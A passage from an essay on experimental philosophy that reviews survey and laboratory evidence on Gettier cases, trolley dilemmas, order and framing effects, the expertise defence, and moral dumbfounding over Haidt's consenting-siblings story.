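| Gerald identifies a barn | 63 | 50 | 20 |
| Emma identifies a diamond | 35 | 18 | 10 |
| All stories | 57 | 43 | 18 |

Hall and colleagues say that people were 1.86 times more likely to attribute knowledge in the ordinary cases. That figure appears to be a ratio of odds, and the difference looks smaller in percentages, at 57% against 43%. The difference varied little between places but a good deal between stories. Most people thought that Darrel knew even when he was lucky, and most thought that Emma didn't know even when nothing unusual happened, perhaps because they doubted that a shopper can recognise a diamond by looking at it. The researchers excluded almost half of those who completed the survey, mostly for misunderstanding at least one story or leaving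 questions unanswered.

These results are a weaker test of Gettier's own verdict than they might seem. Smith and Paul both reason from something false, whereas Gerald looks at a barn and sees that it is one, and philosophers have long disagreed about whether someone in his position knows it's a barn. Together, the studies suggest that people in many cultures distinguish knowledge from being right by luck, but they don't show that people everywhere agree about which kinds of luck rule out knowledge, or that nearly everyone shares the philosophers' verdict on any one story.

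### Differences between groups

In 2019 the philosopher Joshua Knobe argued that philosophical intuitions vary surprisingly little between demographic groups. He pointed out that later studies had often failed to reproduce early reports of differences, and that researchers kept finding the same patterns in very different cultures, including some that nobody had predicted. Stich and Edouard Machery replied that his picture of the research was seriously misleading, and cited many studies in which groups did differ.

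Their own work on Gettier is some of the best evidence for Knobe's view, but other cases are less favourable to it. The philosopher Saul Kripke imagined that the logician Kurt Gödel had stolen his famous theorem from an unknown man called Schmidt. Kripke thought that even when someone has heard of Gödel only as the discoverer of the theorem, that person's use of the name "Gödel" refers to the thief and not to Schmidt. In a 2004 study by Machery, Stich and two colleagues, American students agreed with Kripke more often than students in Hong Kong did. Several later studies found the difference again, though some researchers who reworded the questions did not.

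Stich and Tobia list other reported differences, some of which later researchers failed to reproduce. In one study, philosophers whose first language was Dutch, German or Swedish gave different verdicts about knowledge than native English speakers did, although both groups read the stories in English. Some verdicts also change with the order in which people read the cases. The evidence is too mixed to support a general claim about philosophical intuitions. A philosopher who relies on a verdict needs evidence about that verdict or very similar ones, but most cases in the philosophical literature have never been tested on anyone outside the profession.

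Stich and Tobia note that people with the same cultural background disagree about Gettier's cases, so disagreement would remain even if groups never differed. Some of it may be mere inattention or misreading. If the cases are used to study knowledge itself, any real disagreement means that some of these people are wrong, but if they are used to study people's concepts of knowledge, each person could be right about their own concept.

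### Why agreement is not enough

Agreement would be good evidence of truth if people reached their verdicts independently and were each more likely to be right than wrong. Surveys can't establish that people are likely to be right, and verdicts aren't independent when the same misleading experience shapes them. A survey on the rod and the slot would probably have found wide agreement on the wrong answer in all 17 languages, because everyday experience misleads everyone about simultaneity in the same way.

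It is less obvious that everyone could be wrong about knowledge, since the word "know" gets its meaning from the people who use it. But usage doesn't settle every question about what a word applies to. In 1818 a New York jury decided that whale oil was fish oil, and many English speakers at the time would have agreed. Zoologists eventually persuaded people that whales aren't fish, because a classification based on anatomy and descent explains more than one based on shape and habitat. Brian Weatherson argued in 2003 that the same might be true of knowledge. A simple theory that explains a lot and fits most of our verdicts could be correct even if it conflicts with a few, so justified true belief might be knowledge after all.

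This is possible, but Weatherson's proposal would need the kind of support that reclassifying whales had. Zoologists could say what people gained by separating whales from fish. Someone who wants to count Smith's belief as knowledge should likewise be able to say what we would gain by ignoring the difference between Smith and someone who was right for good reason.

We would plausibly lose a way to pick out reliable sources of information. The philosopher Edward Craig suggested in 1990 that people need the concept of knowledge for this purpose. Smith would give a correct answer if someone asked him how many coins the successful applicant has, but anyone who relied on people in his position would usually be misled. If Craig is right, people in any society would have a use for a concept that excludes luck like Smith's. That would explain why the verdict is so widespread and give us a reason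 to accept it that doesn't depend on how many people do.

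## The runaway trolley and what verdicts on imagined emergencies show

A reason like Craig's for trusting moral verdicts is harder to find. Moral philosophers often test a principle against their reactions to imagined emergencies, the best known of which involve a runaway trolley (a tram). Psychologists have studied people's answers to these cases for decades, and a few have staged versions with real victims.

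### The cases and the principles they test

The British philosopher Philippa Foot described the original case in 1967. The driver of a runaway tram can only steer it from one track to another. Five men are working on the track ahead and one man on the other, and the tram will kill anyone in its way. Foot compared the driver with a judge facing rioters who will kill several people unless someone is convicted of a crime. The judge can stop them only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Most people think the driver should steer towards the one man but the judge must not frame anyone, although each act would kill one person to save several.

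One explanation is the doctrine of double effect, which holds that causing a harm as a side effect of doing good can be permissible even when causing the same harm as a means would be wrong. The driver would be relieved if the man on the side track managed to cling to the tunnel wall as the tram passed, but the judge's plan works only if the innocent man dies. Foot herself preferred the explanation that the duty not to harm people is stricter than the duty to help them. The driver will kill someone whichever way he steers, so he should kill as few people as possible. The judge, however, must either kill one person or fail to save others from the mob.

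Judith Thomson, who also invented the violinist story, published new versions in 1976 and 1985. In one, a bystander at a switch can turn the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one man. If he does nothing, he lets five people die but kills nobody. Most people still think he may turn the trolley, which is a problem for Foot's explanation. In another, someone on a footbridge can stop the trolley only by pushing a large man into its path, and most people think this is wrong. In a third, the side track loops back towards the five, so turning the trolley saves them only because it hits the one man and stops. Thomson thought an extra stretch of track could hardly make turning the trolley wrong.

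| Case | The choice | Does the plan need the victim? | Usual verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tram driver | Kill one or kill five | No | May steer towards the one |
| Judge | Kill one or let several die | Yes | Must not frame him |
| Bystander at the switch | Kill one or let five die | No | May turn the trolley |
| Footbridge | Kill one or let five die | Yes | Must not push |
| Loop | Kill one or let five die | Yes | May turn it, according to Thomson |

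Foot's principle distinguishes the driver's case from the judge's, but not the bystander's case from the footbridge case. Double effect distinguishes both pairs, but it seems to give the wrong verdict on the loop case.

These comparisons support or refute a principle only if the verdicts are correct. Correctness is easy to confuse with whether people would give the same verdict if irrelevant details changed, or whether they would act on it. A verdict that changes with irrelevant details is poor evidence about morality. But a stable verdict can be mistaken, and people may fail to act on a correct one.

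### Reading the same cases in a different order

The order in which someone reads two cases doesn't affect what is right in either. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) varied the order for professional philosophers, other academics and non-academics. Among philosophers, 54 per cent gave the switch and footbridge cases the same rating when they read the switch case first, and 73 per cent did when they read the footbridge case first. The figures were 55 and 71 per cent for other academics, and 53 and 68 per cent for non-academics.

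In a later, larger study, *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone rated the switch case and one other case, in which someone either pushes a man into the trolley's path or drops him into it by pulling a lever. They used a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), with 4 as neutral.

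| Action | When read first | When read second |
|---|---|---|
| Turning the trolley at a switch | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Dropping a man by pulling a lever | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Pushing a man by hand | 5.5 | 5.2 |

When the push came first, the rating of the switch fell by a whole point, from mildly good to very slightly bad, while the rating of the push hardly changed. People who have just condemned the push tend to judge the switch more harshly, but people who have just approved of the switch don't soften nearly as much towards the push. As a result, the share of people who rated the two equally bad or good rose from 24 per cent to 45 per cent when the push came first.

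How much this order effect matters depends on what a philosopher wants the cases to show. The footbridge verdict, used to argue that killing one person to save five can be wrong, is steadier than the switch verdict, used to argue that it can be acceptable. The case for the doctrine of double effect relies on both verdicts, because the doctrine's appeal is that it explains why they differ. On average, people still rated the push as worse than the switch in either order, but the size of the difference depends partly on which case they saw first.

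The order of the cases can arguably be relevant to the verdict. A reader who starts with the footbridge may realise that the man on the side track is just as innocent as the man on the bridge, and reasonably judge turning the trolley more harshly. But people who knew both cases before the experiment would already have had the chance to make that comparison, so the order should have affected them less.

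### The claim that philosophers are better judges

Many philosophers responded to the early surveys by saying that researchers had asked the wrong people. They argued that philosophers have no more reason to care about untrained verdicts than physicists have to revise their theories when untrained people have mistaken ideas about motion. Horvath (2022), in *On the Role of Intuitions in Experimental Philosophy*, calls this the expertise defence and distinguishes two versions.

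On the bolder version, philosophers are masters at judging cases, as some people are masters at chess. An average club player can expect to beat an international master in roughly six games out of a thousand, but Horvath finds no comparable gap between philosophers and other people. For example, 84 per cent of philosophers of language shared Kripke's verdict on the story of Gödel and Schmidt, compared with 77 per cent of lay people. Such small differences make it hard to dismiss lay verdicts as the work of beginners, though they don't show that philosophers judge badly, since both groups might judge well. Chess players, Horvath adds, improve by studying thousands of positions and getting quick, clear feedback on their judgments, which a student of ethics can't get on a trolley case.

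On the more modest version, philosophers understand words like "wrong" no better than anyone else, but are less easily influenced by order and wording. The 2015 study tested this under conditions that should have favoured philosophers. Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half the participants to consider arguments on both sides, variants of the case and other ways of describing it, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long as the others, but the order of the cases affected them just as much. It also affected philosophers who already knew the cases, claimed expertise on them, or said they had held stable opinions beforehand. Among professors specialising in ethics, 26 per cent rated the two cases equally when the switch came first, and 56 per cent when it came second. The figures for the other philosophers were 42 and 52 per cent, though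 the larger effect among the ethicists may be due to chance.

Wording had an even greater effect. In another question, a disease threatened 800 people, and some participants chose between saving 200 for certain and taking a one-in-four chance of saving all 800. Others read the same options described by how many people would die. Across this question and a similar one about a nuclear accident, 32 per cent of philosophers chose the gamble when the options mentioned lives saved, and 79 per cent when they mentioned deaths. For other academics the figures were 43 and 83 per cent. The psychologist David Mandel has suggested that people take "200 will be saved" to mean "at least 200", which would make the change of answer reasonable. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that even experts on this problem, who would know that the numbers were exact, showed the effect.

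Some findings that cast doubt on philosophers' judgements have not held up. In 2012, 62 per cent of philosophers who had read the switch case first endorsed the doctrine of double effect, but only 46 per cent of those who had read the footbridge case first did, suggesting that the order of two stories could influence which moral theory a professional accepts. In 2015 the figures were 59 and 62 per cent, so the effect had disappeared. Other researchers reported that philosophers judged an act differently when they imagined doing it themselves, and that the smell of disinfectant influenced their moral judgements. Horvath reports that a large experiment he ran with Alex Wiegmann failed to confirm the effect of imagining oneself doing the act, and that studies like the disinfectant one have generally proved unreliable.

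The expertise defence therefore fails for the trolley cases, at least as a reason to think that training protects people from being influenced by the order in which they see the cases. Philosophers may still have relevant expertise that a questionnaire doesn't measure. They know which principles a verdict would support and what others have said against those principles, and they may reconsider a verdict over many years.

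*On Second Thought* (Kneer, Colaço and colleagues, 2021) reports attempts to make lay people think harder about four philosophical topics outside ethics. The researchers imposed delays, offered money, asked for reasons and used a task designed to encourage analytical thinking, but none of this changed people's verdicts. They point out that they tested only a "thin" kind of reflection, involving time, attention and effort. Some philosophers have in mind a long conversation in which someone draws out the consequences of a verdict and offers other ways to understand the case. Such conversations may well make verdicts steadier or better, but defenders of this view need to explain why such conversations hadn't made the 2015 study's self-described experts any less sensitive to order.

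### Conflict within one person

Knobe (2026), in *Conflicting Intuitions*, argues that in philosophy's long-running debates, the same person usually feels drawn to both answers and then has to pick one. He thinks this conflict, rather than a difference in intuitions between people, explains most splits in their verdicts, such as 80 per cent saying that pushing the man is wrong and 20 per cent saying that it isn't.

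Some of his evidence comes from studies that let people express both reactions. In the ancient puzzle of the Ship of Theseus, an owner gradually replaces every plank of a ship, then builds another ship from the old planks, and the question is which ship is the original. When researchers made people choose, 60 to 70 per cent picked the repaired ship in about half of the 25 samples. Vilius Dranseika later let people answer that it makes sense to call either ship the original, and most did. In a study of free will, most participants agreed with statements that acting on your own values is enough to make a decision "up to you", and also with statements that it isn't.

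For the trolley cases, Knobe relies more on psychological theory. On one account, people estimate an action's value by working out its consequences, but they also attach a value directly to certain kinds of action, such as pushing someone off a bridge. The same person can therefore feel that pushing would be best, because it saves four more lives, and that it would be wrong. Knobe cites earlier research suggesting that people who accept the sacrifice do feel this conflict. He describes the evidence for his general view as "moderate", and the evidence for these cases is fairly indirect.

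Knobe and Ivar Hannikainen have since looked for such conflicts in fifteen thought experiments, according to a summary of their work posted by Bauer (2026) on the Experimental Philosophy Blog. In one study they asked people whether they felt torn, and in the other they tracked people's mouse movements, since a hand may drift towards one answer before settling on another. They found conflict in both studies, but more in some cases than in others. The more popular an answer was, the more likely people who rejected it were to feel drawn to it.

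This changes what a majority answer means. If the 20 per cent who would allow the push don't feel that it is wrong, then a fifth of people lack the intuition that a famous argument against utilitarianism starts from. If they feel that pushing is wrong but decide that the number of lives matters more, then nearly everyone may share that intuition. The 80 per cent may likewise feel that the number of lives is a reason to push. On this view, the percentages show how people resolved a conflict in a few seconds, and Knobe sees little reason for a philosopher who has thought about it for years to defer to their answers.

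His work with Hannikainen suggests that the percentages are still somewhat informative. Popular answers attract even people who reject them, so a large majority is some evidence that one intuition is more widespread than its rival, though not that it is correct.

Conflict between intuitions within each person would also help to explain the order effects. Reading the footbridge case first may change which intuition a person follows without getting rid of either, so the intuitions could be fairly stable even though the final verdict isn't. But an argument against utilitarianism depends on the final verdict, because a utilitarian can admit to feeling that it would be wrong to push the man, as long as she concludes that it would be right.

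### Mice, meals and electric shocks

Verdicts on imagined cases might also fail to match what people do. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) brought 192 students one at a time into a laboratory in Ghent. Each student saw two cages, one holding five mice and the other holding one. An experimenter explained that in 20 seconds a machine would give the five mice a very painful but nonlethal shock, unless the student pressed a button to shock the single mouse instead. The machine didn't actually shock any mice. Another 83 students read a description of the same situation and said whether they would press the button.

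Of the students in the real situation, 84 per cent pressed the button, while 66 per cent of those who imagined it said they would. The students had judged ten traditional dilemmas beforehand. Those who were more willing to sacrifice one to save several were more likely to say they would press the button, but Bostyn and colleagues found no clear link between these earlier answers and what students did when the mice were in front of them. The answers did predict how much those students doubted their choice and how uncomfortable they felt.

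Only about 30 of the 192 students left the button alone, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest link. Students said afterwards that they had been, on average, 55 per cent sure that the mice would receive no shock. Bostyn and colleagues point out that most students felt very uncomfortable, and that leaving out the most sceptical ones did not change the results. Still, many students may have thought the test was probably harmless.

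Bostyn and Roets (2019) answer further objections from other psychologists in *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*. Anthony Evans and Mark Brandt noticed that the original analysis had found a link in one group and none in the other, but had not tested whether the two groups differed. They ran that test and found no statistically significant difference. Bostyn and Roets accept this and concede that their study was too small for the comparison. Dillon Plunkett and Joshua Greene combined the students' two ratings of each dilemma into a single score and found a borderline link with real choices. Bostyn and Roets object to combining the ratings. Plunkett and Greene also argued that the trolley cases are useful mainly for showing why one person judges two cases differently, rather than for predicting who will act. That is a fair defence of the cases as a tool for psychologists, and it is close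 to how Foot and Thomson used them.

An earlier experiment found a gap in the opposite direction. In 2014 Natalie Gold, Andrew Colman and Briony Pulford gave people a choice about meals for children in a Ugandan orphanage. Five children would lose a meal unless the participant clicked a switch, which would make one other child lose a meal instead.

| Who chose, and about what | Said they would act | Acted |
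|---|---|---|
| Students in Ghent, shocks to mice | 66% | 84% |
| British participants, children's meals | 91% | 80% |
| Chinese participants, children's meals | 73% | 49% |

People sacrificed the one more often than the imagined case suggested when the victims were mice, and less often when they were children. Bostyn and Roets point to other differences between the studies. The meals existed only because of the experiment, so the children were better off whatever participants chose, and any loss would happen weeks later on another continent, while the mice were in the room. With so many differences, nobody can use these studies to work out a general correction for imagined answers.

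In 2015 Gold and her colleagues added a version of the footbridge, in which participants could save five children's meals by dragging a photograph of another child into the path of the threat. More people judged it permissible to click the switch than to drag the photograph, as in the traditional cases. But they found no significant difference in how many people actually took each action. The contrast that interests philosophers may therefore be clearer in people's judgments than in their actions, though failing to find a difference is weak evidence that there is none.

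The most realistic test so far used human victims and real pain. *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* reports two studies in which 794 participants in total could let two people receive painful electric shocks or have a third person shocked instead. Bostyn explains in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality* that participants had answered traditional dilemmas two weeks earlier. To redirect the shock, they had to walk up to the third person, look them in the eye and press a button on their shoulder.

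This time the earlier answers did predict real choices, but the link was moderate according to the summary of the research and very modest according to Bostyn. Participants then watched the shocks and faced the same choice again. About a third changed their decision, mostly to share the pain more evenly. Bostyn adds that a person's first choice did not predict the second.

### Why a gap between words and conduct doesn't settle what is right

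Suppose a student says that she would redirect the shock, but does nothing when the time comes. She may have lost her nerve, or been unable to look a stranger in the eye and hurt him. Her answer was a poor prediction of her behaviour, but redirecting the shock could still have been right. People often fail to do what they correctly believe they should, and breaking a promise doesn't show that promises don't matter. Participants in the mouse study answered the question "Would you press the button?", so they were predicting their behaviour rather than judging what is right.

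A gap is more informative when people act differently because they have noticed something relevant that was missing from the imagined case. Participants in the shock experiment gave several such reasons. Some thought that two people would suffer less because they had each other for company, while the third was already unlucky to be sitting alone. Others didn't want to hurt the same person twice. Some said that fate had decided where everyone sat, and that they didn't want to be responsible for choosing the victim.

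If pain is easier to bear in company, counting victims doesn't measure the harm correctly, and even a strict utilitarian might leave the two to be shocked. Those who changed their minds the second time weren't necessarily inconsistent either, because by then some of the people had already suffered and others hadn't. The philosophers who changed their ratings with the order of the cases, by contrast, had been given the same facts. The wish to avoid responsibility is harder to assess, because it might express a principle against harming people or only a dislike of being blamed.

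People's reasons can be mistaken, and some people may have thought of theirs only after giving their verdict. A good check is to add the missing detail to the story and ask for a new verdict, much as one can add to Gettier's story that Smith has no other evidence about the coins. Some of the reasons people gave about the shocks would not apply to the trolley, because companions are little comfort in a sudden death and people cannot take turns being killed, as they can with shocks.

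Readers of the trolley stories must also accept things that no real bystander could know, such as that a man's body would stop a trolley and that the five workers couldn't jump clear. In real life, pushing someone off a bridge on such a guess would be reckless as well as violent. Readers who condemn the push may be influenced by doubts about whether the plan would work, even though the story stipulates that it will, just as people who picture lead and cork in a vacuum may still imagine them falling through air.

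Another problem is that the footbridge and switch cases differ in more than one way. The person on the bridge uses the man as a means, but also pushes him by hand. Schwitzgebel and Cushman included the lever to separate these features. Combining both orders, the average badness rating was 5.3 for pushing the man, 4.5 for dropping him and 3.7 for turning the trolley. Dropping him uses him as a means just as pushing does, so about half of the gap between the push and the switch has nothing to do with double effect. Yet only 11 to 14 per cent of the philosophers said that harming someone in a personal, face-to-face way is worse. A defender of double effect would do better to rely on the lever case, where the contrast with the switch is smaller but easier to interpret. (Greene and Peter Singer use the influence of physical contact in a broader argument against such intuitions.)

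In 2008 Thomson herself gave up one of the verdicts that made the cases famous. She added a third option, in which the bystander can turn the trolley onto himself. She thought that morality doesn't require him to die for the five, but that if he isn't willing to do so, he has no right to make the man on the side track die for them instead. She concluded that he may not turn the trolley onto that man even when he can't sacrifice himself. Her argument can be disputed, since someone might be entitled to protect his own life and still be permitted to choose the smaller loss among strangers. But it provides a reason to reject the usual verdict on the switch, and neither a survey nor a real choice about electric shocks could provide one alone.

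## The consenting siblings and whether a feeling of wrongness is a reason

Thomson changed her verdict on the switch because she had found an argument against it. But people often condemn an action without being able to give any argument, and the psychologist Jonathan Haidt wrote a story to show this. Julie and Mark, a sister and brother at college, are travelling together in France. One night they decide that it would be interesting to have sex. Julie is already taking the pill, and Mark uses a condom as well. They both enjoy it but decide not to do it again, and they keep it a secret, which makes them feel closer. Haidt asks whether what they did was OK.

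Most people immediately answer no and start looking for reasons. When they mention inbreeding, an interviewer reminds them of the contraception. When they say the siblings will suffer emotionally, the interviewer replies that no harm came of it. According to Haidt, many people end up saying they can't explain why it's wrong but just know that it is. He and his colleagues called this moral dumbfounding and defined it as "the stubborn and puzzled maintenance of a moral judgment without supporting reasons".

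Haidt used the story to study human psychology. He concluded that quick feelings produce most moral verdicts and that people look for reasons afterwards. Philosophers have used it to ask whether a feeling that the siblings acted wrongly is a reason to believe that they did.

### The interviews in Virginia

The original evidence is thin. *Moral dumbfounding* (Björklund, Haidt and Murphy, 2000) reported interviews with about 30 University of Virginia students and was never published in a peer-reviewed journal. *The causal cognition of wrong doing* (Astuti and Bloch, 2015) describes the design. Each student heard three stories, about the siblings, an act of cannibalism, and a man who steals a drug to save his wife. The experimenter also invited the students to drink juice that had briefly contained a sterilised cockroach, and to sign a paper giving him their soul after death. He played devil's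 advocate throughout. Students could defend their views on the theft, but they struggled to justify their views on the two taboo stories and their refusals of the juice and the contract.

The share of students who said that what the siblings did was OK rose from 20 per cent at the start to 32 per cent by the end. About two thirds still condemned it, but some of them may have had reasons that the interviewer hadn't answered.

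Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, suspected that many students didn't believe the story. They asked 24 other American students to rate parts of it from 0 (not believable) to 100. The average rating was 83 for the claim that the siblings would keep their secret, 25 for the claim that sex wouldn't damage their relationship, and 20 for the claim that nobody would suffer any bad consequences.

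Royzman and his colleagues then repeated the devil's advocate interview with 28 students. Of these, 21 condemned the siblings, and none changed their minds when the interviewer insisted that no harm had occurred or would occur. Before the challenge they picked an average of two reasons from a list of five, but afterwards fewer than one in three picked any. Fifteen agreed at some point that they had no strong reason and just felt it was wrong. Although they would have seemed dumbfounded to an observer, all 21 went on to say that they couldn't believe the act would have no bad consequences. When the researchers pointed out the inconsistency to 17 of them, all 17 agreed that they shouldn't have dropped their reasons. Most explained that they had felt under pressure or had thought the exercise required them to assume no harm.

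Some students even gave up reasons that the interviewer hadn't answered. More than half had said that the act *could* have harmed the siblings. Someone who condemns drunk driving because it could cause harm can still condemn it after learning that the driver got home safely.

In a third study, of 53 students, Royzman and colleagues counted people as lacking a reason only if they accepted that the act was harmless and thought that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong only when it hurts someone. Fourteen students met both conditions, and only four of them condemned the siblings. When interviewed, one of the four withdrew her verdict, another gave up the principle about harm, and a third said he had only been describing what society thinks, which left one dumbfounded student out of 53.

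### How common dumbfounding is

This result depends on a generous standard for having a reason. In *Reasons or rationalizations*, McHugh, McGann and colleagues object that people can agree with a reason on a questionnaire without having based their judgement on it. Someone might feel that the act is wrong and infer that it must do harm. They add that the interviews in the third study put pressure on students to be consistent. In their own work, they credited people with a reason only if they mentioned it unprompted as well as endorsing it, and in a second study they also checked whether people applied it consistently elsewhere. Few people passed all these tests for harm as a reason, and some of the rest admitted to having no reason. This standard may be too strict, since people can rely on a principle and still apply it badly.

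Later studies suggest that dumbfounding is real but much less common than Haidt's interviews implied. In *Searching for moral dumbfounding*, McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2017) repeated the interviews using four stories. In 17 per cent of responses, people admitted they had no reason, and in another 9 per cent they declared the act wrong without giving a reason. In two computer versions, the figures for admitting to having no reason were 20 and 16 per cent.

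McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Just wrong?*, used the method outside the West. After three counterarguments, participants could say that there was nothing wrong with the act, that it was wrong but they couldn't think of a reason, or that it was wrong and they could give a valid reason. In the siblings' case, 7 of 42 Chinese students and 33 of 181 Indian participants chose the second answer. The table gives the Indian percentages for all four stories.

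| Story | Nothing wrong | Wrong, but no reason | Wrong, with a reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siblings have sex | 40 | 18 | 42 |
| Researcher eats flesh from a corpse | 18 | 24 | 57 |
| Someone pushes a man in front of a trolley | 23 | 26 | 51 |
| Man steals a drug to save his wife | 27 | 11 | 62 |

The 18 per cent is a share of all participants, including those who saw nothing wrong in the first place. Among those who still condemned the siblings, about three in ten could give no reason, in both India and China. More people could give no reason for their verdict on pushing the man in front of the trolley, although that act kills someone and breaks no sexual taboo. So running out of reasons isn't limited to harmless or disgusting acts, and it can't by itself be a sign that a verdict is mistaken.

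### Why people run out of reasons

McHugh and colleagues suggest that people learn to classify taboo acts as wrong without ever discussing them. In 2016 a committee of the Scottish Parliament took less than a minute to reject a petition to legalise incest between consenting adults. Someone who grows up hearing no arguments on a subject will have none ready when an interviewer asks, but arguments may still exist.

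In *Dumbfounded by the Facts?*, Kronqvist and Elgabsi (2023) think that the students had a reason and that Haidt refused to count it. In one version he asked about two consenting adults "who happen to be siblings", as if their kinship were a minor detail, though for many readers it is what matters most. One participant answered at once that incest was wrong anyway, an objection that the details about contraception and secrecy don't address. Kronqvist and Elgabsi conclude that Haidt caused the students' confusion by ruling out every reason except harm.

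"Because they are siblings" won't persuade anyone who doesn't already see why that matters. But all reasons stop somewhere, as Chudnoff argued about verdicts on knowledge. A utilitarian who condemns only harmful acts would also struggle if an interviewer kept asking why suffering is bad. Yet people have also stopped at "because they are of different races". Someone who stops at a fact about two people therefore needs some ground for thinking that this fact, unlike race, matters morally.

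Astuti and Bloch, anthropologists who spent years doing fieldwork in Madagascar, offer a different explanation. People there say that incest brings *loza*, or disaster, in which crops fail, canoes overturn and children die, even if the couple never knew they were related. When the anthropologists asked why, people couldn't give an answer that satisfied even themselves. Astuti and Bloch think the question makes people imagine a society where siblings may have sex and no family role is secure, and that the Virginia students may have been imagining something similar. They haven't tested this on students. If the explanation is right, the students had a reason that concerned a general rule and not just two people in a cabin. That reason might well justify having the rule, but it is a much weaker objection to a single secret breach that doesn't affect anyone else's respect for the rule.

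### The case for trusting the feeling

The bioethicist Leon Kass defended feelings of this kind in a 1997 essay against human cloning. He conceded that "revulsion is not an argument", and that people now calmly accept some things that used to repel them. In crucial cases, however, he thought repugnance expresses a deep wisdom that reason can't fully put into words. His examples included sex between a father and daughter even with consent, eating human flesh, and murder. Nobody can give an argument that is adequate to the horror of these acts, he wrote, and this doesn't make the horror suspect. He concluded that the burden of proof lies with anyone who wants to dismiss a widespread repugnance. (He also gave more ordinary arguments against cloning, for example that it would turn having children into a kind of manufacture.)

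A defender of Kass could explain this wisdom as stored experience. Over many generations, people may have seen what sex between relatives does to families, and kept passing on the aversion after they forgot the evidence. Mach explained our confidence about Stevin's chain in a similar way. But we often see ropes and chains hanging still, so we would soon notice if our expectations about them were wrong. A taboo discourages people from doing the forbidden thing and gives those who do it strong reason to keep quiet, so a mistaken taboo could last for centuries.

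Michael Huemer's defence, which doesn't need any such history, rests on a principle he set out in 2001 and later applied to ethics: if something seems true to you, you have at least some justification for believing it, as long as you have no defeaters. A defeater is a reason to think that the belief is false or that the appearance is misleading. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two lines look different in length, but measuring them shows that they are the same. Huemer argues that we have to start from how things seem, since even a sceptic who argues against his principle uses premises that seem true to her. On this view, if the siblings' act seems wrong to someone, she is entitled to some confidence that it is, even if she can't explain why.

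The principle is modest, because "some" justification may be very little. It also applies only to how things seem, not to emotions. A person may find surgery revolting to watch without it seeming wrong to her, and then her revulsion gives her no justification for condemning it.

An example by the philosopher Susanna Siegel suggests that even this modest principle is too generous. Jill believes, for no good reason, that Jack is angry with her. When she meets him, her belief makes his neutral face look angry. By Huemer's principle, his appearance gives her new support for her belief, although she has learned nothing about him. In the same way, a child who is taught that some practice is wicked may grow up to find it repugnant, and then cite the repugnance as evidence. Learning where the feeling came from might stop it from counting as evidence, but that protects only people who find out. Huemer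 argued in 2008 that emotion, culture and evolution distort many intuitions about particular kinds of act, and that intuitions about abstract moral principles are safer.

### Past mistakes

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum has collected much of the historical evidence against trusting repugnance, especially in *Hiding from Humanity* (2004). Antisemites portrayed Jews as filthy, and high-caste Hindus avoided the touch of people they considered unclean. Disgust at gay men helped keep sex between them illegal. Marriage between people of different races once repelled many Americans. In 1958, only 4 per cent told Gallup that they approved of marriage between black and white people, compared with 94 per cent in 2021.

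Nussbaum also explains that disgust would often go wrong because its central idea is contamination, which spreads by contact and resemblance whether or not there is any danger. The students who refused the juice, for example, knew that the cockroach was sterile. She argues that anger is different because it involves the thought that someone has done wrongful damage, and other people can examine whether that is true.

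This record is a serious problem for Kass, since many of the failures concern sex and the family, where he most wants to rely on repugnance. But it doesn't prove that repugnance is worthless. People also feel repugnance at torture and massacres, and campaigners against slavery deliberately aroused it. Neither Kass's list of cases where the feeling was right nor Nussbaum's list of cases where it was wrong shows how often it is right.

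### Whether disgust makes judgements harsher

Nussbaum's criticisms apply to the verdict on the siblings only if disgust influences it. Psychologists have tested whether disgust affects moral judgement by inducing it in an unrelated way, such as with a foul smell, and then asking people to judge others' conduct. In a 2011 experiment with 57 participants, those who had just tasted a bitter drink judged various acts more harshly than those who had drunk water or something sweet. One of the acts was sex between second cousins. When researchers repeated the experiment in 11 samples with a total of 1,137 people, they found little or no effect.

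*Moral judgment as information processing* reports a meta-analysis, which statistically combined over 50 such studies. The average effect was 0.11 standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen disgusted participant would judge more harshly than a randomly chosen other participant about 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. This small difference disappeared when the researchers corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. The disinfectant studies that Horvath considers unreliable belong to the same line of research.

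These experiments count against the idea that any passing disgust turns into moral condemnation. They are much weaker evidence about disgust at the act itself. Royzman and his colleagues also measured that disgust, and found that students who felt more of it were more likely to condemn the siblings. But the link was no longer significant once they controlled for whether a student believed that the relationship would survive unharmed, which was a much better predictor. The study had only 53 students, so disgust may still have played some part. The feeling of wrongness may also not be disgust, in which case Nussbaum's account of contamination doesn't explain it.

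### The debunking argument

A debunking argument tries to undermine a belief by showing that its cause has no connection with its truth. Peter Singer in 2005 and Joshua Greene in 2008 used such arguments against common moral intuitions, and both discussed Haidt's siblings.

1. The verdict comes from an aversion that evolved because close relatives are more likely to have children with genetic disorders.
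2. The aversion responds to signs of kinship, whether or not the couple could conceive a child.
3. When they can't conceive one, kinship has no bearing on whether sex between consenting adults is wrong.
4. People would therefore feel that Julie and Mark acted wrongly whether or not they did.
5. A feeling that would arise either way is no evidence.
6. Therefore the feeling gives us no reason to think that they acted wrongly.

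The conclusion leaves open the possibility that the siblings did wrong for some reason unrelated to the feeling.

There is decent evidence for premises 1 and 2. The anthropologist Arthur Wolf studied Taiwanese marriages in which the groom's family had adopted the bride as a small child and raised her with him. Though unrelated, these couples had fewer children and divorced more often than other couples, as one would expect if growing up together makes people less attracted to each other. In 2003 Debra Lieberman and her colleagues found that the longer people had lived with a sibling of the opposite sex as children, the more strongly they condemned sex between other siblings. Still, evolution can't be the whole explanation. Astuti and Bloch report that the children of two brothers can marry in some parts of Madagascar, while people elsewhere on the island consider this incest.

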